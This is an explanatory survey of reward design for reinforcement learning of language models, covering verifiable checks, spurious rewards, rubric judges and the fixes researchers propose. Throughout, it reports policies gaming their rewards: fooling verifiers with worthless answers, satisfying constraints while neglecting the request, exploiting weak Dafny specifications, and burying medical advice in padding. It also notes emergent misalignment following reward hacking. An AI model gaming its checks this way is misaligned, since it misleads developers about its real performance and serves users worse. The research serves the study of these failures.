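Yes, although a program fails in different ways from a learned reward model. A program that compares two numbers gives no credit for a confident tone or a long answer, so a policy can't use these to raise its score, as it can with a learned reward model. But training still pushes the policy toward whatever passes the check, whether or not the developers wanted it, so the policy may be able to game the program. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, is hopeful because the program replaces a learned component that could be gamed, and DeepSeek gave a similar reason for using rules to train R1-Zero.

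A checking program can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. It can also work as written and still test something narrower than the goal.

### How much do mistakes matter?

Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability $p$. The check wrongly rejects a fraction $f_n$ of right answers and wrongly accepts a fraction $f_p$ of wrong ones. The share of rewarded answers that are right is then

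$$\frac{p\,(1-f_n)}{p\,(1-f_n) + (1-p)\,f_p}$$

A check that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones is much less reliable on hard problems. If the policy is right 25% of the time, 1,000 answers include 250 right ones, of which 200 pass, and 750 wrong ones, of which 75 pass, so 73% of the rewarded answers are right. If the policy is right only 2% of the time, 16 right answers and 98 wrong ones pass, and the share falls to 14%.

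Even then, random mistakes slow training more than they misdirect it. A right answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, whatever the success rate, so over many attempts training still favors right answers. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If one kind of wrong answer always passes, it earns 1, more than the average right answer, and training will make it more common. The 10% error rate measured at the start is then a poor estimate of the error rate later in training.

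Rejecting a correct answer usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because the policy gains nothing by seeking out rejections. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false acceptances lowered agents' final scores more than false rejections did in simulated environments where vision-language models, which match images with text, supplied the reward. Those rewards came from learned models, so the result only suggests that the same is true of programs that check answers.

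### Right answers marked wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong final answer, but they reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 8,000 model-written answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the known correct answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

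Three widely used rule-based verifiers were tested on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. On general science questions, one verifier accepted just 47% of correct answers. Some of the correct answers they rejected differed from the reference answer only in their units, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Others could be matched only with context, since 0.5π and 90° are the same angle but not the same number.

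These mistakes affected stronger models more, partly because those models solved complex problems whose answers the rules couldn't parse. The program may therefore reject more right answers as a policy improves during training. The policy can learn to write answers in a form the program recognizes, but if the program rejects every right answer to a problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem under GRPO.

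Developers know about the problem. Before training Skywork-OR1, its team read through a sample of results from several verifiers and dropped two of the verifiers (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025). They warned that Math-Verify, the one they kept, could still fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

Huang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers by adding a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The rules checked each answer first, and the model checked only those they rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. Training took about 26% longer, but training the rules-only policy for longer didn't close the gap. On the general science questions, the gain was 3.6 points.

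*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared one rule-based verifier with 13 model-based ones and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. Long expressions, for example, are harder to compare than numbers because two can be equal without looking alike.

### When a model does the checking

A model-based verifier is learned, so it can be gamed as a reward model can. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small verifier to recognize more right answers, and it became more accurate by the usual measure. Among answers the rules had rejected, it found 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct.

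The verifier turned out to be a worse reward. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. The policy had learned to produce some answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. Its best benchmark average was 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone, and training eventually collapsed. This is the same overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured with reward models, and it occurred even though the verifier was given the correct answer.

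To measure how common the weakness was, the team built 13 kinds of worthless answer from 471 problems and tested a range of verifiers on them. One small mathematics model accepted one kind 78% of the time. Larger models accepted fewer worthless answers, but size alone did not solve the problem. A general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% on average, while a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

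Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before deciding were easier to fool than those trained to give only a verdict. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because misleading text can steer the reasoning. They then trained a policy against a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gave only a verdict, and the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

Before fine-tuning, the small verifier accepted more than a fifth of several kinds of worthless answers. The policy trained with that version never exploited this weakness, perhaps because the policy wasn't strong enough to find it. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a stronger policy won't exploit the same verifier.

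### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a policy's improvement when trained with a check doesn't always mean it learned something from the check. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and replaced the usual check with increasingly poor ones. Before training, the model had solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

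| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. The two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Meta's Llama models gained little from the poor rewards and sometimes got worse.

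One reason was that Qwen2.5-Math already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with poor rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it.

Shao and colleagues tested whether writing Python caused the accuracy gains or only accompanied them. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by about 22 points. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the box reward disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers that contained no Python still raised accuracy on MATH-500, so the use of Python can't fully explain the gains.

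Random rewards can reinforce a model's existing habits, even though random advantages in GRPO average zero and should cancel out. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to the clipping step. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the policy gives one token a probability of 10% and another 90%. The first token reaches the upper clipping limit at 12%. Beyond that, positive advantages no longer raise its probability, but negative ones still lower it. The second token's limit would be 108%, which it can't reach, so clipping never blocks increases in its probability. Over many updates, this asymmetry makes tokens that were already likely even more likely.

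Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably reproduce the gain over 650 steps, although individual runs rose or fell by chance. The first version of the paper still left the exact mechanism open, but in a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping.

Other researchers have offered different accounts:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test problems in its training data. Shao and colleagues' own results offer some support. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 contest, written after the models' training data ended, the poor rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.
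- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes memorization, so it can't show how much of the gain came from it.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. On its account, random rewards with clipping mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over different answers.
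- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that poor rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. The effect therefore seems to depend on how well a model already suits a task, and not only on its family.

These accounts are partly compatible, since clipping could make a memorized answer more likely as well as a coding habit. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection, questioning the scores that such papers report for models before reinforcement learning. They argued that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few examples. The starting score depends heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the standard one.

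Correct rewards still gave the largest gains, and in OLMo the only substantial ones. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code also rose at first, but then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, which suggests that it was learning more than to use code more often. But a higher benchmark score alone can't show that a check is sound. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with meaningless rewards as a control.

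*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RLVR with correct rewards made models more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but reduced the range of problems they could solve in many attempts. This suggests that much of the training selects among solutions the model could already produce.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A policy can also game a check that makes no mistakes if the check covers only the form of an answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when such a check supplies the reward.

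One study used IFBench, a benchmark that adds a checkable constraint to an ordinary request. A program measured the share of answers that met the constraint, and language models rated how well each answer served the request on a scale from 1 to 10. The current models that were best at meeting constraints tended to write worse answers. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for the explanation it wrote in response to one request. When a constraint required the answer to include exactly five numbers, it wrote little except five numbers. That answer received full marks from the program but a quality score of only 2.00.

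Yoon and colleagues then trained models on about 95,000 constrained requests, using the program's output as the reward, in five set-ups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of answers meeting the constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on requests where the model had met the constraint before training, so the decline was not only due to satisfying harder constraints.

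Released models show a similar pattern. The Allen Institute published versions of its OLMo 3 models from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version met more constraints but wrote worse answers. OLMo 3's training included other tasks too, so unlike the controlled runs, this comparison can't isolate the cause.

Keeping the model closer to the reference policy helped little. With a KL penalty strong enough to preserve the quality of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers, the share meeting the constraint rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. Earlier researchers had added a learned preference reward model or asked a language model whether each answer fulfilled the request. Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid the extra model, so their method, CALIF, uses the frozen reference policy instead.

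Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token that the reference policy gives an answer when it sees the request without the constraint. An answer that ignores the request should have a low $\ell$. Before training, the reference policy writes one answer with the constraint and one without, and their values of $\ell$ become the limits $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. With $r_c$ for the fraction of constraints met, the reward in the usual case, where $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, is

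$$r = \begin{cases} r_c & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_c + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_c > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The upper limit exists because the policy can game log-probability too. When the researchers rewarded a high $\ell$, the policy wrote long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With both limits, the five set-ups averaged 34.6% on constraints and 4.59 on quality. With CALIF, the researchers therefore gave up more than half of the gain on constraints to keep the answers useful.

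An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a reward from a 30-billion-parameter judge scored slightly higher on quality than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but met fewer constraints. The quality comparison is biased toward the judge, which used the same instructions as the model that rated the final answers. All the quality scores come from models, which can also be wrong. Still, the drop from 4.51 to 2.96 is large, and answers that contain little besides the required numbers are plainly bad.

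### Tests, proofs and specifications

Software tests try only some inputs, so a program can pass them all without doing what its author intended. Formal verification seems to solve this problem, because software proves that the program meets a developer's precise specification on every possible input. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used such a proof checker as the reward for training open models to write programs in Dafny, a language designed for verification.

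The share of reward earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications with programs that met every stated condition without solving the intended problem. After he removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work using the checker's feedback, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training both changed, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but the second is a more credible measure of skill.

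This is about as strict as a check can be, and it was still possible to game. The proofs were valid, but the specification did not exactly match the problem.

### Reward hacking in production training

The harm may spread beyond the task. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to bad behavior in unrelated situations. In the original 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and act deceptively.

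MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) summarize the result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, writing that models that discovered how to hack the reward went on to behave badly elsewhere. If so, the harm from a flawed test can extend beyond the task it checks.

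It is unclear how general the effect is. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report some of it outside production training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack rewards and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. That experiment used only reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's synthetic documents may explain part of the difference.

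Agents can also target the scorer itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluation organization METR, found that agents in a July 2026 evaluation seemed driven mainly by understanding how they were scored.

Replacing a reward model with a program shifts the main source of error from a network's learned judgment to the difference between what the program checks and what its developers intended. Developers can find many of a reward model's errors by comparing its scores with people's choices. In Tan's first run, measuring the checker's accuracy would not have revealed the fault, because every verdict was correct. Someone could find it only by comparing the programs with what the tasks were supposed to ask for.

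## What scores the answers that no program can check?

Other language models do most of the scoring when no program can check an answer, such as whether a story is good or whether medical advice suits the person asking. In RLHF, a scalar reward model scored such answers with a single number and no explanation. Developers now often use a language model that writes its verdict as text. Some give this judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Others train it to judge, which makes it a generative reward model, and some do both. People still supply part of the standard, but how much varies a lot between systems.

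### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of principles in ordinary language and had a language model apply them. The model first criticized and rewrote its own answers in light of the principles, and was trained to imitate the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fit a principle better. These choices replaced human labels of harmfulness in training a standard reward model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

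Constitutional AI kept the scalar reward model but changed the source of its training data. For harmlessness, a model compared responses using principles that people had written.

The same principles applied to every request, so they had to be general. A principle about avoiding harm gives little help in deciding whether a reply about a baby's fever should ask how old the baby is. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) place these fixed principles at one end of a range and rubrics written for a single prompt further along it. They describe the principles as a Bayesian prior over possible criteria, and the rubric as that prior updated on the prompt. They add that not every system on this range does exact Bayesian updating.

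### Rubric rewards

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can check one at a time. The criteria can come from experts, a language model or both. In the most fine-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the judge decides only whether an answer does something, not how well.

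A formula then turns the verdicts into a reward. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, take theirs from HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. Only the positive weights count in the denominator, so an answer that does everything right gets a reward of 1.

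Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever and the rubric has four criteria:

| The answer includes | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to seek urgent care | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| A question about the baby's age | +3 | No | 0 |
| Advice to give fluids | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| A drug that is unsafe for babies | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The points add up to 3 and the positive weights to 10, so the reward is 3/10. Leaving out the drug would have raised it to 7/10. Unlike a scalar reward model's score, this one comes with reasons, so a developer who disagrees with it can see which criterion to change.

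Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubric-based rewards with GRPO in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Plesner and colleagues report that training this way on synthetic medical data improved results on HealthBench. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues wrote a checklist for each instruction, trained with DPO, and found that weighted checklists worked better than reward models.

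*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a later test of the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, with a separate policy for each of four domains: medicine, science, dialogue and writing. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6 for the 4-billion-parameter models and from 44.0 to 50.4 for the 8-billion-parameter models. But models trained only to imitate example answers released with one of the rubric datasets reached 45.0 and 49.9. On these averages, reinforcement learning against a rubric had little advantage over imitating good examples.

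### How to train a generative reward model

A rubric still needs a judge to apply it, and many requests have no rubric. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a judge to compare answers to any request. The judge started from a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as Nemotron 3 Nano, the model whose answers it would score. The largest InstructGPT model, by contrast, was much larger than the reward model that scored its answers.

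The training went as follows:

1. NVIDIA gathered pairs of answers with labels. Most of the sources it names are human preference data: HelpSteer3 and part of a public collection from LMArena, a platform on which people compare models. It added a synthetic set about safety. Each answer has a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Each pair also has a ranking from 1, if the first answer is far better, to 6, if the second is.
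2. Every pair went into the dataset in both orders, so that the judge could not do well by favoring whichever answer came first.
3. The judge read the conversation, the latest request and both answers. It wrote out the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then gave two helpfulness scores and a ranking.
4. A formula compared these three numbers with the labels.
5. GRPO made the more accurate assessments more likely, using eight attempts at each pair.

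With $h_1$, $h_2$ and $k$ for the labeled scores and ranking, and hats for the judge's own numbers, the reward is

$$R = -10\,F - |\hat h_1 - h_1| - |\hat h_2 - h_2| - |\hat k - k|$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge gives 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3. It is off by one twice, so its reward is −2. The same numbers in the wrong format would earn −12.

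This is reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, because a program can compute the reward by subtracting one number from another. For most of the data, though, the program checks the judge's agreement with a person's opinion. The formula ignores the written reasoning, so the judge can reason in any way that leads to the right numbers, and nobody has labeled good and bad arguments for it.

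NVIDIA chose a generative reward model because several earlier papers had found that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models, which should make them harder to exploit. The reward model improved steadily during training on two public benchmarks for judges and on an internal test.

### How the judge scores a group of answers

The judge compares two answers at a time, but GRPO needs a reward for each of 16 answers to a prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes only 16. Each answer is in two comparisons, once in each position, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If both answers in a comparison get the same helpfulness score, the judge's ranking breaks the tie. For example, if both score 4 and the ranking is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. An answer's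 reward may depend partly on its neighbors in the circle.

During training, Nemotron's responses quickly grew longer. NVIDIA did not consider this reward hacking, because most of the extra text was in the reasoning, which was not included in the judge's input. The policy apparently learned to produce longer reasoning for slightly better answers, even on requests that needed little reasoning.

The remedy was another formula, which NVIDIA's researchers wrote by hand and combined with the learned judge's score. Within each group, it rewarded shorter reasoning and shorter answers, with the shortest of each earning up to half a point more than the longest. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer could each earn another half point, but only if the judge's score put them at or above the group's 80th percentile. Responses became 30% less wordy without losing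 accuracy.

### A policy that judges its own answers

DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4 without any scalar reward model. It still used rules and tests for mathematics, code and other tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it prepared training prompts with rubrics and had the policy itself judge the answers. Reinforcement learning improves the same network at both writing and judging answers together.

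DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can use its own reasoning to extend them to new tasks. The earlier R1 used separate reward models. DeepSeek also describes the new judge's scores as highly robust, but gives no supporting figures and no comparison with a separate judge. It doesn't explain what earns the model a reward for judging, though agreement with the human annotations is the most likely basis.

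A separate reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes unless developers keep retraining it, whereas a judge that is also the policy improves along with it. But a model that misses a mistake while writing may well miss it again while judging, and training would then reward the mistake.

An experiment by Plesner and colleagues shows that the risk is real, at least for small models. They trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with the original Qwen3 8B as the judge, and the model scored lower after training than before. This judge agreed with much stronger models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did, yet training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies. However, DeepSeek's judge is far larger and learns to judge during training, while the Qwen judge was fixed.

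In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Huawei trained a judge without human labels. Several frontier models scored sample answers to questions about images against a rubric, and the judge, a smaller model, learned to reproduce their median score on each criterion. It reached 95.0% accuracy on single criteria in a held-out test.

| Scorer | What people supply | What models supply |
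|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model in RLHF | Comparisons of answers | Scores for new answers |
| *Constitutional AI* (harmlessness) | Principles | Comparisons, and scores for new answers |
| Rubric with a ready-made judge | Criteria, if experts write them | Verdicts, and often the criteria |
| Nemotron 3 Nano's judge | Most of the helpfulness scores and rankings | Written reasoning, and scores for new answers |
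| DeepSeek-V4's judge | A small set of annotations | Verdicts, from the policy itself |
| Yu and colleagues' judge | No labels for the judge | Criteria, labels and verdicts |

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. Ivison and colleagues had found earlier that training with a reward model that scored much higher on a benchmark could produce a slightly worse policy. Two papers from 2026 tested whether a higher score leads to a better policy when the judge is a language model.

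Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes deciding the winner of each pair. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it as their gold judge, like the gold model of Gao and colleagues, and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts on further stories.

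One kind of smaller judge gave only a verdict and learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts. The other kind wrote out its reasoning first and learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate than those that gave only a verdict.

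Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train policies with online DPO. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge picked the better one, and the gold judge later rated the policies' stories. In seven of eight matched settings, training with the less accurate, verdict-only judge produced the better policy. On average, that policy peaked 126 Elo points higher, which on the usual chess scale corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

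Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling 130 points on average from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained by a reasoning judge of the same size, peaked at 803 and dropped to 501. It was then behind a policy that scored 542 with a reasoning judge that had not been trained to judge.

The researchers also saved copies of a reasoning judge at several points in its training. The copy from step 250 agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time and the copy from step 300 agreed 82.3% of the time, but training with the step-250 copy produced the better policy. This is only one experiment, but both copies are the same kind of judge, so a difference between the two kinds can't explain the result.

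Raychev and colleagues suggest that rewarding a judge only for its verdict may teach it reasoning that works on human-written stories but fails as the policy's stories become more unusual. This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that mathematics verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easier to fool. Alternatively, the gold judge may simply favor the same kinds of stories as the verdict-only judges, since it also gives only verdicts and comes from the same family of models. When a different judge compared the best stories from two of the settings, the policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the question.

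A high rating from the gold judge doesn't guarantee good writing. In one setting, the top-rated policy trained with a verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold judge is given only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that a policy keeps repeating an opening.

Bigger judges helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best verdict-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters. In a formula fitted to the results, doubling the size of a verdict-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points, and doubling the size of its policy with about 176. Swamy and colleagues, however, had found that a reward model much larger than the policy did no better at picking summaries. The results may differ because judging stories is harder, or because the story judge has to stay reliable through a whole training run.

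### How good does a cheap judge have to be?

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions, with judges chosen from 52 candidates. They used three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as references for testing the judges and grading the trained models.

The measure of agreement was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses criteria that the reference counts as met or credits criteria that it does not. Training with very weak judges lowered policies' scores. LFM2 24B, with an F1 of 0.54 on hard medical questions, left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its untrained score. Above that level, F1 predicted the trained policy's score poorly. GPT oss 20B agreed with the references better than Grok 4.20 did, yet an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored only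 0.37 on medical questions, against 0.46 with Grok. Two versions of Gemma 4, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76, produced equally good policies on the hard questions.

A cheap judge was often good enough. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. On average, policies trained with Gemma as the judge came within about 0.01 of the best score and captured 95% of the available improvement. But the researchers picked Gemma after seeing these results, so its margin may be smaller on new tasks. They didn't train a policy with Claude as the judge because of the cost, so nobody knows whether it would have done better.

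Training might tolerate a judge's mistakes partly because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a judge wrongly credits all eight answers in a group with meeting the same criterion. Every reward rises by the same amount, so the advantages and the training don't change. A mistake matters only if it changes how the answers compare, and it matters more on a criterion with a large weight. F1 counts all these mistakes equally. Plesner and colleagues point out this mismatch, but they didn't measure which mistakes caused which results.

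The two papers agree that a test on a fixed set of answers can expose a very bad judge but can't reliably pick the best of the rest. Both sets of results also fit a judge somewhat larger than the policy it trains. Raychev and colleagues favor larger judges and Plesner and colleagues favor cheap ones, but Gemma 4 26B was still more than three times as large as the policies it trained. Size alone isn't enough, as LFM2 shows. Both papers also rely on language models for the final grades. In the medical study, two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors. This is reassuring about verdicts on single criteria, but the check didn't test whether meeting the criteria makes an answer good.

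### Higher scores and worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt rubric-based rewards. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges with a rubric preferred the model after training, but judges without one preferred it before training. The gains were mostly in completeness and on criteria that an answer can meet just by including something. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that omit important ways an answer can go wrong.

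*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the effect in medicine with two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for the specific question, the figure papers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practicing clinicians wrote to check whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. The training never used the clinicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers for both scores.

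Training Qwen3 4B on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Two judges that saw the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model on medical questions, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. In reply to a message that said only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. One criterion is that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

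In the example rubric above, an answer with only the urgent-care advice earns 5/10, and so does one that omits this advice but asks about the baby's age and mentions fluids. A weighted sum lets a policy make up for missing the most important item with points that are much easier to find.

The researchers confirmed this without training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. Recommending a needless, risky test made almost no difference, because no criterion forbade it. A developer could run this check before paying for a training run.

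They then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Reward for Qwen3 4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
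| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and new weights barely helped. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning, much as Yoon and colleagues found with checkable instructions. Imitating the dataset's example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data can't be at fault. It helped to stop scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may still be partly right, since no way of combining the criteria can penalize a fault that none of them covers.

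Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers don't know why writing was different. The two judges without a rubric disagreed in science, where one almost always preferred the trained model and the other almost always preferred the untrained one. The evidence of reward hacking is therefore strongest in medicine, where the held-out criteria and both judges agree.

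These results also limit what we can conclude from Plesner and colleagues' work. They too trained their medical policies on a weighted sum without an effective KL penalty, and used the rubric score as their main measure. A judge that looks good enough by that measure could be training a policy to bury its advice. They noticed that answers drifted in length but did not test for reward hacking.

### Repairs

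ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_g W_g\, s_g}{\sum_g W_g}$$

$W_g$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in group $g$, and $s_g$ is 1 if the answer meets every positive criterion in the group and avoids every negative one, and 0 otherwise.

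In the fever example, suppose one group contains the urgent-care advice and the unsafe drug, with a combined weight of 9, and the other contains the baby's age and fluids, with a combined weight of 5. An answer with only the urgent-care advice now earns 9/14, or 0.64. An answer with only the question about age and the advice on fluids, which tied with it under the weighted sum, now earns 5/14, or 0.36.

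Grouping also makes isolated easy points less valuable. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them half the time each, independently. Meeting the third then earns the group's weight only a quarter of the time. Each group has a failure clause, which cancels its credit if the answer, for example, delays urgent care. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training starts.

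With ProRubric, the reply about the baby's fever was half as long and met both of the clinicians' criteria. But the trained model's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can raise the reward, and answers remained about three times as long as before training. Putting every criterion into a single group would stop one group from making up for another, but it leaves GRPO little to learn from, because every answer then got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers.

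Other researchers have tried dropping criteria at random during training so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. Another approach is to record which criteria depend on others, so that an answer that misses a step gets no credit for later steps that depend on it.

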